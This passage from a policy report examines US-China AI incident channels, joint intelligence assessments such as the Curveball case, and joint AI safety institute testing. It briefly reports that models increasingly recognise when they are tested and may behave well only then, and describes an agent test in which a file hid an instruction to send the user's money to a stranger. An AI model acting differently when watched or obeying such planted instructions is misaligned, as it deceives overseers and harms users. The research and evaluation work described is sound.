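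Ding's argument is plausible, but a few cases are not enough to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of good relations between governments. Russia was friendly and short of money in the 1990s, and the United States paid for much of the work. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, after it annexed Crimea, although the scientists had known each other for two decades. Their trust helped the projects work but couldn't stop politicians from ending them. Safety technology can also make a weapon more useful, since a government with reliable locks on its warheads can station them in more places.

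The same distinction applies to AI. The United States could tell China that AI agents should be tested without internet access, and Chinese laboratories could act on that advice without American help. Teaching them to notice when a model is hiding its abilities would require researchers from both countries to test models together, and might reveal how American laboratories build theirs.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

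American and Chinese officials first discussed AI in this format during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that, before the summit that followed, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

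The White House published the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text followed on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the name SI and includes a promise to hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses AI and gives the date as "in November". Neither passage defines an incident or obliges anyone to report one, which matters more than the harmless difference in names.

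Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November, which the Treasury released the next day. He said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, and that the two governments expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release. He gave no start date and did not explain how alerts would be handled, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted.

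The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added few specifics. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

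The officials' own round of talks was separate. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments had set it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. As of late November, neither government appeared to have published a result. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

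Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that present relations allow. He told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. But he thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has ruled out letting the dialogue move towards global governance. Melanie Sisson of Brookings also expects no breakthrough, but says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

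The two views are compatible. The hotline was also a modest agreement, and it was useful in 1967 without any improvement in relations. But a modest agreement does not necessarily grow, as the history of the Moscow warning centre shows.

### What the channel still needs

Triolo's first condition for the channel is that companies be required to report incidents to their own government. The United States was still developing such a requirement in October.

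The governments also need a threshold for when an incident requires an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, identifies the main dispute as who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. It says that China wants reciprocity and does not want Washington to define such a threat alone. If each government judges seriousness for itself, it can always explain a missing alert by saying that the incident did not seem serious. A factual trigger, such as the unauthorised access by an agent that Triolo expects, would be harder to evade, because a government could still lie about what happened but could not excuse its silence as a difference of opinion.

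A trigger based on companies' agents would miss some dangerous mistakes. According to the same commentary, which cites CNN, an AI chatbot wrongly told American military analysts in spring 2026 that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. American forces were reportedly preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. Neither government has confirmed the story, and the commentary is a weak source. If the story is true, the two countries came close to a military confrontation even though no model had escaped and no company had anything to report.

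A warning channel also needs people to receive alerts and respond to them. The Norwegian rocket notice of 1995 and OpenAI's email to Services Australia each reached an office that did not pass it on in time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would follow an alert. Triolo expects both sides to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions. Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent leads the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, but neither a treasury nor a trade delegation normally monitors computer intrusions overnight. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already does this kind of work and could take it on,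 though China would need to name an equivalent.

Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the governments protect what they send. The 1963 encryption method shows that rivals can secure a message in transit, but controlling what the recipient does with it is harder. Under New START, each side could publish data about its own forces but needed a joint commission's agreement to publish what it had learned about the other's. An AI agreement could copy that rule, but no rule would stop China from using an American notice to find the same weakness in other American systems.

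A sender will therefore want to leave out details, but the recipient may not believe a vague alert. In The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Suppose Beijing finds an American agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington sent it on purpose. Suppose also that Washington would have an 80 percent chance of sending a short alert after a real accident, and a 60 percent chance of sending the same alert as a cover story after a deliberate attack. The alert would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 43 percent.

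Suppose the alert lists every machine the agent entered and explains how to remove it. An attacker would rarely reveal this, perhaps with probability 0.1. An honest government would also hesitate, so assume it would do so with probability 0.5. Beijing's estimate that the sender is an attacker would then fall to 17 percent. These invented numbers illustrate a real problem for the sender, because the details that make its alert believable are the ones it most wants to protect.

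### When one side stops answering

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over a secure line, but China refused. Six months earlier, China had cancelled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two countries did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023. Washington tended to treat these calls as a safety device, but Beijing tended to withhold them to show displeasure.

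The AI channel may be vulnerable to the same treatment, because the governments are negotiating it as part of their trade consultations. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent, who is supposed to build the channel, said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China left the trade talks over chips, it might also stop answering AI alerts, when both governments would be unusually ready to suspect an attack.

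Even a true warning may fail if the recipient distrusts the sender. In 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for CIA information that helped Russia prevent a bombing in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin publicly called such Western warnings blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. The cooperation in 2017 had not built enough trust to survive the war in Ukraine.

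On the whole, these channels have reduced misunderstanding much more than they have raised trust. Trust between Washington and Moscow rose in the late 1980s after sacrifices that went far beyond exchanging information. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Notices and inspections let the Americans confirm that the Soviet missiles were gone, so exchanging data helped build trust by making a real sacrifice visible. The United States and China have so far made no comparable sacrifice that their channel could report.

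A channel between Washington and Beijing could serve as a hotline. A daily test message would cost almost nothing and would show each side whether the other was still listening. If the tests stopped, both governments would know before the next incident that they needed another way to reach each other.

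## Agreeing on a threat assessment and checking its evidence

If the United States told China that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network, Chinese officials would still have to judge whether the intrusion was an accident and whether it was likely to happen again. Members of an AI consortium could make such judgements together. They would then have a shared assessment of the danger to act on, and each would see how the others treat inconvenient evidence. But each would also be relying on informants it had never met and tests it had not run.

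### How governments could write an assessment together

No treaty sets out a standard method, but national intelligence services already have practices that a consortium could combine. Suppose five allied governments suspect that the windowless building from the earlier example is a secret data centre. They need to begin with a question whose answer they can later check, such as whether the building will hold more than 10,000 working AI chips by the end of 2027. If they ask only whether it is a threat, they may end up answering different questions, because one government may think about cyberattacks and another about trade.

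Each government then contributes its evidence, including any that points the other way. One might have the intercepted email about chips, while another has an informant who saw refrigeration equipment and thinks the building is a cold store. If the second government has been pressing for sanctions on the building's owner, sharing the informant's report weakens its own case. That is a sign of good faith, since a government that wanted to manipulate the group would have withheld the report.

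Analysts grade each piece of evidence before combining it with the rest. Many NATO members' intelligence services give the source a letter from A to F for its past reliability and the report a number from 1 to 6 for how likely it is to be true. Separate grades help because an honest informant can be wrong. A doubtful rumour from an informant with an excellent record might be graded A4.

The governments next state a probability, preferably as a number because they define words like "unlikely" differently. It means 20 to 45 percent in the American standard for intelligence reports, but roughly 25 to 35 percent in the British one. They also state how confident they are in the estimate. An analyst can put the chance that a coin lands heads at 50 percent with high confidence, because she knows how coins behave. If she puts the chance of a secret data centre at 50 percent after reading one email,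 her confidence should be low, because the next report could change her estimate a lot.

If four governments think the probability is 70 percent and the fifth thinks it is 30 percent, the assessment should give both figures rather than the average of 62 percent, which matches no government's estimate. It should also name the dissenting government and explain that government's reasons.

### Ways to reach a false agreement

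Governments that want to present a united position may settle on wording that hides their disagreement. In 1951 American analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Negotiation can also weaken the wording. Government representatives from 195 states approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. Critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. But this approval process also makes governments more willing to accept the findings, so a consortium would have to decide how much precision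 to give up to get its members' agreement.

Counting one source twice can badly distort an estimate, and originator control helps analysts avoid this mistake. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that the building is a data centre, and an informant reports chips there. If that report is four times as likely when the building is a data centre as when it isn't, it should raise their estimate to 50 percent. But if three allies each send a report from this same informant and the analysts treat the reports as independent, their estimate rises to 94 percent, although the second and third reports added no new information.

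A member can also mislead the group without lying, by withholding reports. If it has six reports that point to chips and four that point to a cold store, and shares only the six, its partners may grade all six correctly and still reach the wrong answer. As the earlier calculation showed, members also have less incentive to keep sharing honestly when nobody can detect such withholding.

### Curveball

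On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Investigators found no such factories after the invasion. According to the National Security Archive, Powell's claim depended mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from an informant codenamed Curveball.

In 2004, President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman to find out what had gone wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission reported in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's suspected weapons.

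Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed their accounts to the Pentagon's DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports from him to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans refused to let American officers question him directly. They said he would not talk to Americans, and several times they said he spoke no English. They did let an American meet him in May 2000 to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The American noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

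The DIA's human intelligence service did nothing to check Curveball, because it saw its job as passing on his reports and thought analysts should judge them. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible, and it was. In the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, they called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his account made technical sense, but a reader would have thought they meant he was reliable. Using a letter to rate the source's reliability and a number to rate the information's credibility would have kept the two judgements separate.

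The estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the three others had supplied one each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story in 2003. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited a meeting at which all the participating services had judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, but this foreign support was not independent confirmation because the services were all judging the same man's statements.

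Once the analysts believed Curveball, they no longer treated contrary evidence as a reason to doubt him. When satellites could not find the mobile factories, they concluded that Iraq had hidden them well. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* adds that his account even influenced assessments of subjects on which he claimed no inside knowledge.

In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. According to a CIA division chief, a German official told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be making things up, and that the German service would deny this if asked. On 19 December an officer from the same CIA division argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball, but a weapons analyst argued the opposite and won.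 The next day the Germans again refused access to Curveball but agreed to let the United States use his information publicly.

Powell heard none of this. The division chief remembered warning the CIA's director and deputy director, but both later told the commission that he had never raised such concerns with them.

Agencies could record dissent in the estimate, and the State Department's analysts did so to dispute the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. But this procedure was for agencies that disagreed with a conclusion. The CIA officers doubted a source, and they had not helped write the estimate. A consortium would need a way for the people who handle informants to attach a warning to every assessment that relies on those informants.

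The Germans finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004. The interviewers showed him that a six-foot wall would have blocked the route he had described for the trucks, and he could not explain the discrepancy. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there in 1998. The CIA formally withdrew his reports that May.

Earlier access to the source might not have prevented the mistake. The commission agreed that American leaders should have pushed harder for it, even if that damaged relations with the Germans. But it put more blame on the analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq, which made one unchecked source seem sufficient. With those assumptions, the analysts had explained away an empty satellite photograph, and they might have done the same with an awkward interview.

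The commission also reported finding no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that nobody could yet tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard. There is better evidence of pressure after the war. Analysts told the commission that CIA managers were slow to abandon Curveball partly because of how doing so would look to their superiors and the White House. In a consortium, a government that had already persuaded its allies to impose sanctions would face similar pressure to stand by its informant.

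### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Curveball's inventions and the forged documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger made other governments warier of American intelligence. That wariness still mattered in November 2021, when the American intelligence director, Avril Haines, briefed NATO allies on Russia's preparations to attack Ukraine. Over the following months the United States and Britain shared intelligence unusually widely and made some of it public. In January 2022 Britain named a politician who it said was being considered by Moscow to lead Ukraine. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later.

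Some allies had seen the warnings and still thought an invasion unlikely. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that Russia would lose far too much by conquering Ukraine and that Putin had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

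None of these governments disputed that Russian troops were gathering, since commercial satellites had photographed them. The governments disagreed about what Putin intended. Washington and London kept their most informative sources on his intentions secret, so their allies had to accept part of the argument on trust.

Governments that accept the same evidence can still disagree if they started from different estimates. Suppose the warnings were six times as likely if Putin meant to invade as if he was bluffing. A government that had thought the chance of an invasion was 40 percent should have raised it to 80. A government that had started at 10 percent should have raised it only to 40, and could honestly still have called an invasion less likely than not. If memories of Iraq made the second government treat the warnings as only twice as likely, it should have reached 18 percent. These invented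 numbers show why sending the French more photographs of tanks might not have changed their minds.

The French were also right about how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion, though many of them expected Kyiv to fall within days. An intelligence service therefore needs to explain each forecast, even if its last one was accurate.

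The dated public warnings let everyone compare the forecast with what happened, so they probably restored some of the credibility lost over Iraq, at least as far as competence goes. But warnings are hard to score because a warning can change the event it predicts. If publicity had persuaded Putin to send his troops home, sceptics would have remembered the warnings as a false alarm.

### Public assessments of AI and secret ones

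Governments already have two international assessments of AI that require no access to secrets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on what the most capable general-purpose models can do and how they could cause harm. The series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The second assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025 and which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026).

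| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel | Secret joint assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 independent writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Intelligence analysts whom the members employ |
| Evidence | Existing research | Scientific evidence | Intercepts, informants, satellite images and company secrets, as well as research |
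| Disagreement | The rules require authors to state where and why experts disagree | A general note that no member endorses every point | Named dissents, if the governments agree to record them |
| Government influence | More than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, but the writers control the text | The General Assembly sets the mandate, but members act independently of governments | Governments choose the question, control the evidence and decide who reads the result |

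The public reports cover general dangers but offer little on particular suspects. Pouget and colleagues found that the first version of the Safety Report, in 2024, had no way to take in classified or proprietary information. Its successor could warn that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, but published research would offer little basis for judging whether a particular government was hiding a data centre.

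Rivals can use the public reports more easily, since neither has to rely on the other's spies. The United Nations gives its panel's assessments to all member states at the same time, so no government learns the findings first. The list of countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report includes China but not the United States, so the report is less useful as common ground between the two.

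The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets out rules that require the Safety Report to acknowledge expert disagreement. In 2024 the Irish representative on the advisory panel put on record that the tone was too negative, so readers knew who objected and to what. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the UN report smooths over disagreement, although documenting it is part of the panel's mandate.

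Pouget and colleagues recommended that governments help write the UN's report, as they do at the IPCC, so that governments would accept its findings. The UN chose independent experts instead and presented their report to governments in Geneva in July, but a government that dislikes a finding can point out that it never approved the text.

The two public reports also draw on much of the same research, and Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. If both reports find that a danger is growing, a government should not count them as two independent confirmations.

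### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

AI security institutes have tested whether they get the same results from the same model. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 96.4 percent in the American one.

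The institutes then exchanged code and compared the model's answers. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the programs let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. If the institutes had exchanged only their scores, the Americans might have thought the Singaporeans careless, and nobody would have learned why the results differed.

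On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British score was 73.3 out of 100, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions, and no team had made a mistake that needed correcting. The British score is closer to what an ordinary user might get. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which is what a threat assessment usually needs, because an attacker will put in the effort to get it.

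The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented another exercise in Paris that February, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. The institutes then tested AI agents and published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States, which had helped lead the first round, was not listed as a participant.

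*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tests that included fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Two agents were tested on 156 tasks in each language. In one task, a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of cases on average, and the smaller one in about 23 percent.

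The institutes also had two other AI models grade the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The AI graders classed one task as harmless even though it asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. The human graders sometimes disagreed with one another too, for example about whether sending personal data to a doctor was acceptable.

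In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two agents on 79 hacking tasks from a collection called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, giving each agent ten attempts at every task. One agent solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did so on 45. So if one institute reported that an agent could break into a system and another reported that it couldn't, both could be telling the truth.

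Even the testers' own accounts differ. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F's performance hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short summary of the same work, has the two models the other way round. Someone presumably swapped the labels. The mistake is harmless, but a government that received only the summary could not have noticed it.

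The institutes' July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), includes some rules that address these problems. It recommends that evaluators score all answers the same way but adapt their instructions to each model when measuring its best performance. It also recommends that they record each change and compare automatic grades with human ones. The guide does not cover how to interpret the results, which is what a threat assessment would need most.

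### What a recipient can check

A recipient can try to reproduce a test result, which isn't true of most things a consortium would share. To do so, it needs the same version of the model, the test questions and the code. Anyone could download Llama, but access to an unreleased American model would require the developer's cooperation and perhaps the US government's consent. Test questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous, so the most worrying results will often be the hardest to check.

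It is easier to confirm that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a partner reports that a model broke into a copy of a bank's network, the recipient can check by repeating the attack. But a few failed attempts are only weak evidence that a model is incapable of the attack. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail all of ten independent attempts about 35 percent of the time.

A recipient could also reproduce a wrong result. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, two rival governments could run that test, get identical results and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

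Governments can check some other claims with their own resources. They can photograph a suspected data centre, or search their own logs for an intrusion that a partner has reported. Checking an informant's claims is harder, because the government supplying the intelligence has good reason to hide his identity. It could still let a partner submit questions for him, or hand over transcripts of his interviews. The CIA asked the Germans for Curveball's transcripts less than two weeks before Powell's speech, and still had not received them three days later.

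Members cannot check an adversary's intentions this way. A government could know exactly how many chips a rival had and which models it was training, and still not know whether the rival meant to attack. In 2022, France had good evidence about Russia's army but misjudged what Russia's president intended. Members can compare a rival's statements with its conduct and revise their estimates, but they will sometimes have to act while they disagree.

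A recipient also cannot be sure that a partner has sent everything. A consortium could ask each supplier to declare in writing whether it holds evidence against the conclusion, even if it cannot share that evidence. Nobody could verify the declaration at the time, but if the evidence later came out, a government would find a signed false statement much harder to explain than an omission, which it could excuse as an oversight.

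## Giving national intelligence to an international inspection body

An inspection body can follow up a member's intelligence by asking to visit the site, which a partner government often cannot do. If members of an AI consortium sent their suspicions to such a body, they would need to trust the inspectors but not each other's informants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used its members' intelligence in this way since the early 1990s. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that the practice creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but that arms control cannot be verified effectively without it.

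### Two sites in North Korea

The IAEA's inspectors originally concentrated on sites that governments had declared, where they measured the nuclear material and compared it with the government's accounts. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could inspect undeclared sites and use information from its members. Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they need information about where to look. National intelligence agencies help by giving them what Baker calls "voluntary tips".

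The first big test came in North Korea. American satellites had photographed two undeclared sites near the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and someone had apparently tried to disguise one of them. The United States gave the images to the IAEA, even though they would reveal how good its satellites were.

The agency could compare the images with its own evidence. North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one campaign in 1990. But inspectors' samples from Yongbyon indicated at least three campaigns over several years, so the country might have had much more plutonium. Waste from the two sites could have shown how much. The photographs and samples came from different sources and both suggested that the declaration was incomplete, whereas the foreign services that vouched for Curveball all relied on him.

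In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to nuclear work. Blix's staff then showed the satellite images to the board in a closed session, and the board demanded access. In March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

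The intelligence persuaded the board, but the inspectors were never allowed into the two sites. An inspection body can turn one government's suspicion into a finding that many governments accept, and still have no way to make a state admit its inspectors. But the refusal was informative, because admitting inspectors is a costly signal, as it was under New START.

### Iran and the documents it could not examine

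In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA a set of documents, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described Iranian work on a missile warhead. By November 2011 the agency had received information from more than ten member states, compared it with its own findings and with interviews, and judged it credible overall.

Iran said the documents were forgeries. Some of the governments that supplied them had not allowed the agency to give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer accusations based on papers it could not examine properly. The suppliers had a good reason, since the details might have identified whoever took the documents. But an innocent government would have had the same difficulty defending itself. An AI inspection body would face this problem whenever a tip came from one of the few engineers who knew about a project.

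Members can also use leaks to put pressure on the inspectors. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's alleged nuclear weapons research, which it said came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), people in Vienna speculated that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to prevent negotiations with Iran. The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency refused to confirm or deny that he knew the document. He was right to refuse, because either answer would have revealed something about what members had told him.

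### Forged letters from Niger

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA asked for the evidence in December 2002 and received copies of the supporting letters in February. Its staff soon found gross errors, partly by searching the internet. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

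The agency could do this without spies, but it needed the letters themselves and staff who had no stake in the answer. If Washington had sent only a summary saying that a reliable partner had evidence of a uranium sale, the IAEA would probably have had to report that it could neither confirm nor rule out the sale.

Inspectors also checked other tips from intelligence agencies. Blix, who by then led the UN inspectors responsible for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, later said that they had found something at only three of the suggested sites, and never a weapon of mass destruction. This was strong evidence that the agencies knew less than they thought. But an inspection body that exposes bad intelligence cannot make the supplier change its mind, and the United States and its partners invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement.

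### The inspectors who became a cover for spying

Blix's inspectors had replaced an earlier body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991. UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its staff and intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Iraq moved material and papers before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out what Iraq was hiding and where.

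In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work to collect intelligence for itself. That March, the Washington Post reported that American technicians had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring cameras without telling UNSCOM. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications that had nothing to do with the inspectors' task. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports supported the accusation.

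The revelations ruined any chance UNSCOM had of returning, but they did not end the inspections by themselves. Iraq had already restricted the inspectors' work, and they had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The new body employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments, and Blix insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, so for almost four years nobody could go and check the story Curveball was telling in Germany.

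An AI inspection body would be an even more tempting cover for spying than UNSCOM was. An inspector with physical access to a rival's data centre could perhaps copy model weights worth billions of dollars, whereas UNSCOM's eavesdroppers got only conversations. Blix's one-way rule would help, but members would also need to check the inspectors' equipment.

### Why a body that keeps secrets hears more

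*Secrets in Global Governance*, by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, explains why governments often stay silent about violations they would like to see punished. Revealing what a government knows has an "incrimination benefit", because other states can then act against the violator, but it also has an "adaptation cost", because the violator and others learn how to hide better. For example, when Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

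A government facing this dilemma could publish its conclusion without the source. But it usually has an interest in the outcome, so others may suspect manipulation. It could also share the full evidence with its closest friends. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

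The proposed solution is a body that receives the sensitive details, checks them and tells all its members what it concluded. It needs secure storage, rules about who may see what, and a reputation for unbiased judgement. Members such as Ghana and Estonia then have a reason to believe the conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it, such as a satellite image.

Sharing intelligence with an inspection body can be worthwhile even if the body might leak it. Suppose a government would gain 10 from exposing a secret data centre, but revealing how it found the data centre would do it 15 in harm. The government will not publish. If it tells a body that has a 20 percent chance of leaking the details, the expected harm is only 3, so it should share. It should stay silent if the chance of a leak exceeds two thirds. The numbers are invented, but one official described a similar case to Carnegie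 and Carson. The official said that members of a real organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but used the systems anyway because most states still could not read them. This would be less comforting in a consortium of rivals, since the state most likely to break in may be the one under suspicion.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the argument with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency protected intelligence better, states shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book adds interviews and archival research, and extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment.

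The finding is plausible, but the effect of better safes and stricter rules is hard to isolate. Governments had other reasons to share more in the early 1990s, when the IAEA began to strengthen its handling of intelligence. The discovery of Iraq's programme had frightened them, and the Cold War had just ended. Data on secret disclosures can also include only those that somebody eventually revealed, and disclosures that led to a public confrontation are more likely to have been revealed than those that had no result.

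The United States supported the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal but at first withheld evidence about senior leaders. The tribunal then developed procedures to protect confidential information, including closed hearings, and allowed prosecutors to use intelligence as a lead to find other evidence. American disclosures under these rules helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. An AI inspectorate could likewise use an informant's report to choose which building to visit, and accuse the owner only on the basis of what its inspectors found there.

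Giving an inspection body intelligence about a rival is poor evidence of goodwill, because a hostile state would also want to expose its rival. The body affects trust mainly through its findings. If inspectors visit a suspicious building and find a cold-storage warehouse, the accuser should trust the building's owner more, without having to take the owner's word for what is inside.

### How the proposed AI coalition would use intelligence

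Scher and colleagues propose a US-Chinese agreement that would create a Coalition Technical Body, whose information division would receive what members' intelligence services choose to send. Members would also have to register every cluster of AI chips above a fairly small size, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The body could therefore compare an informant's report with its own records, as the IAEA did with its samples.

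The inspection body would have no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues write that it would be unprecedented to require an international organisation to build an intelligence service good enough to reassure states. They also think it is unnecessary, because a government that regards superintelligence as a grave threat already has good reason to watch for it. This is sensible, because a service staffed by Americans and Chinese would have to spy on the United States and China, and its officers would have to deceive the governments that paid them.

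Scher and colleagues' draft would not require members to spy either, but they would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical monitoring, and not to hide things from that monitoring. The draft also protects whistleblowers, and members are to offer them and their families asylum.

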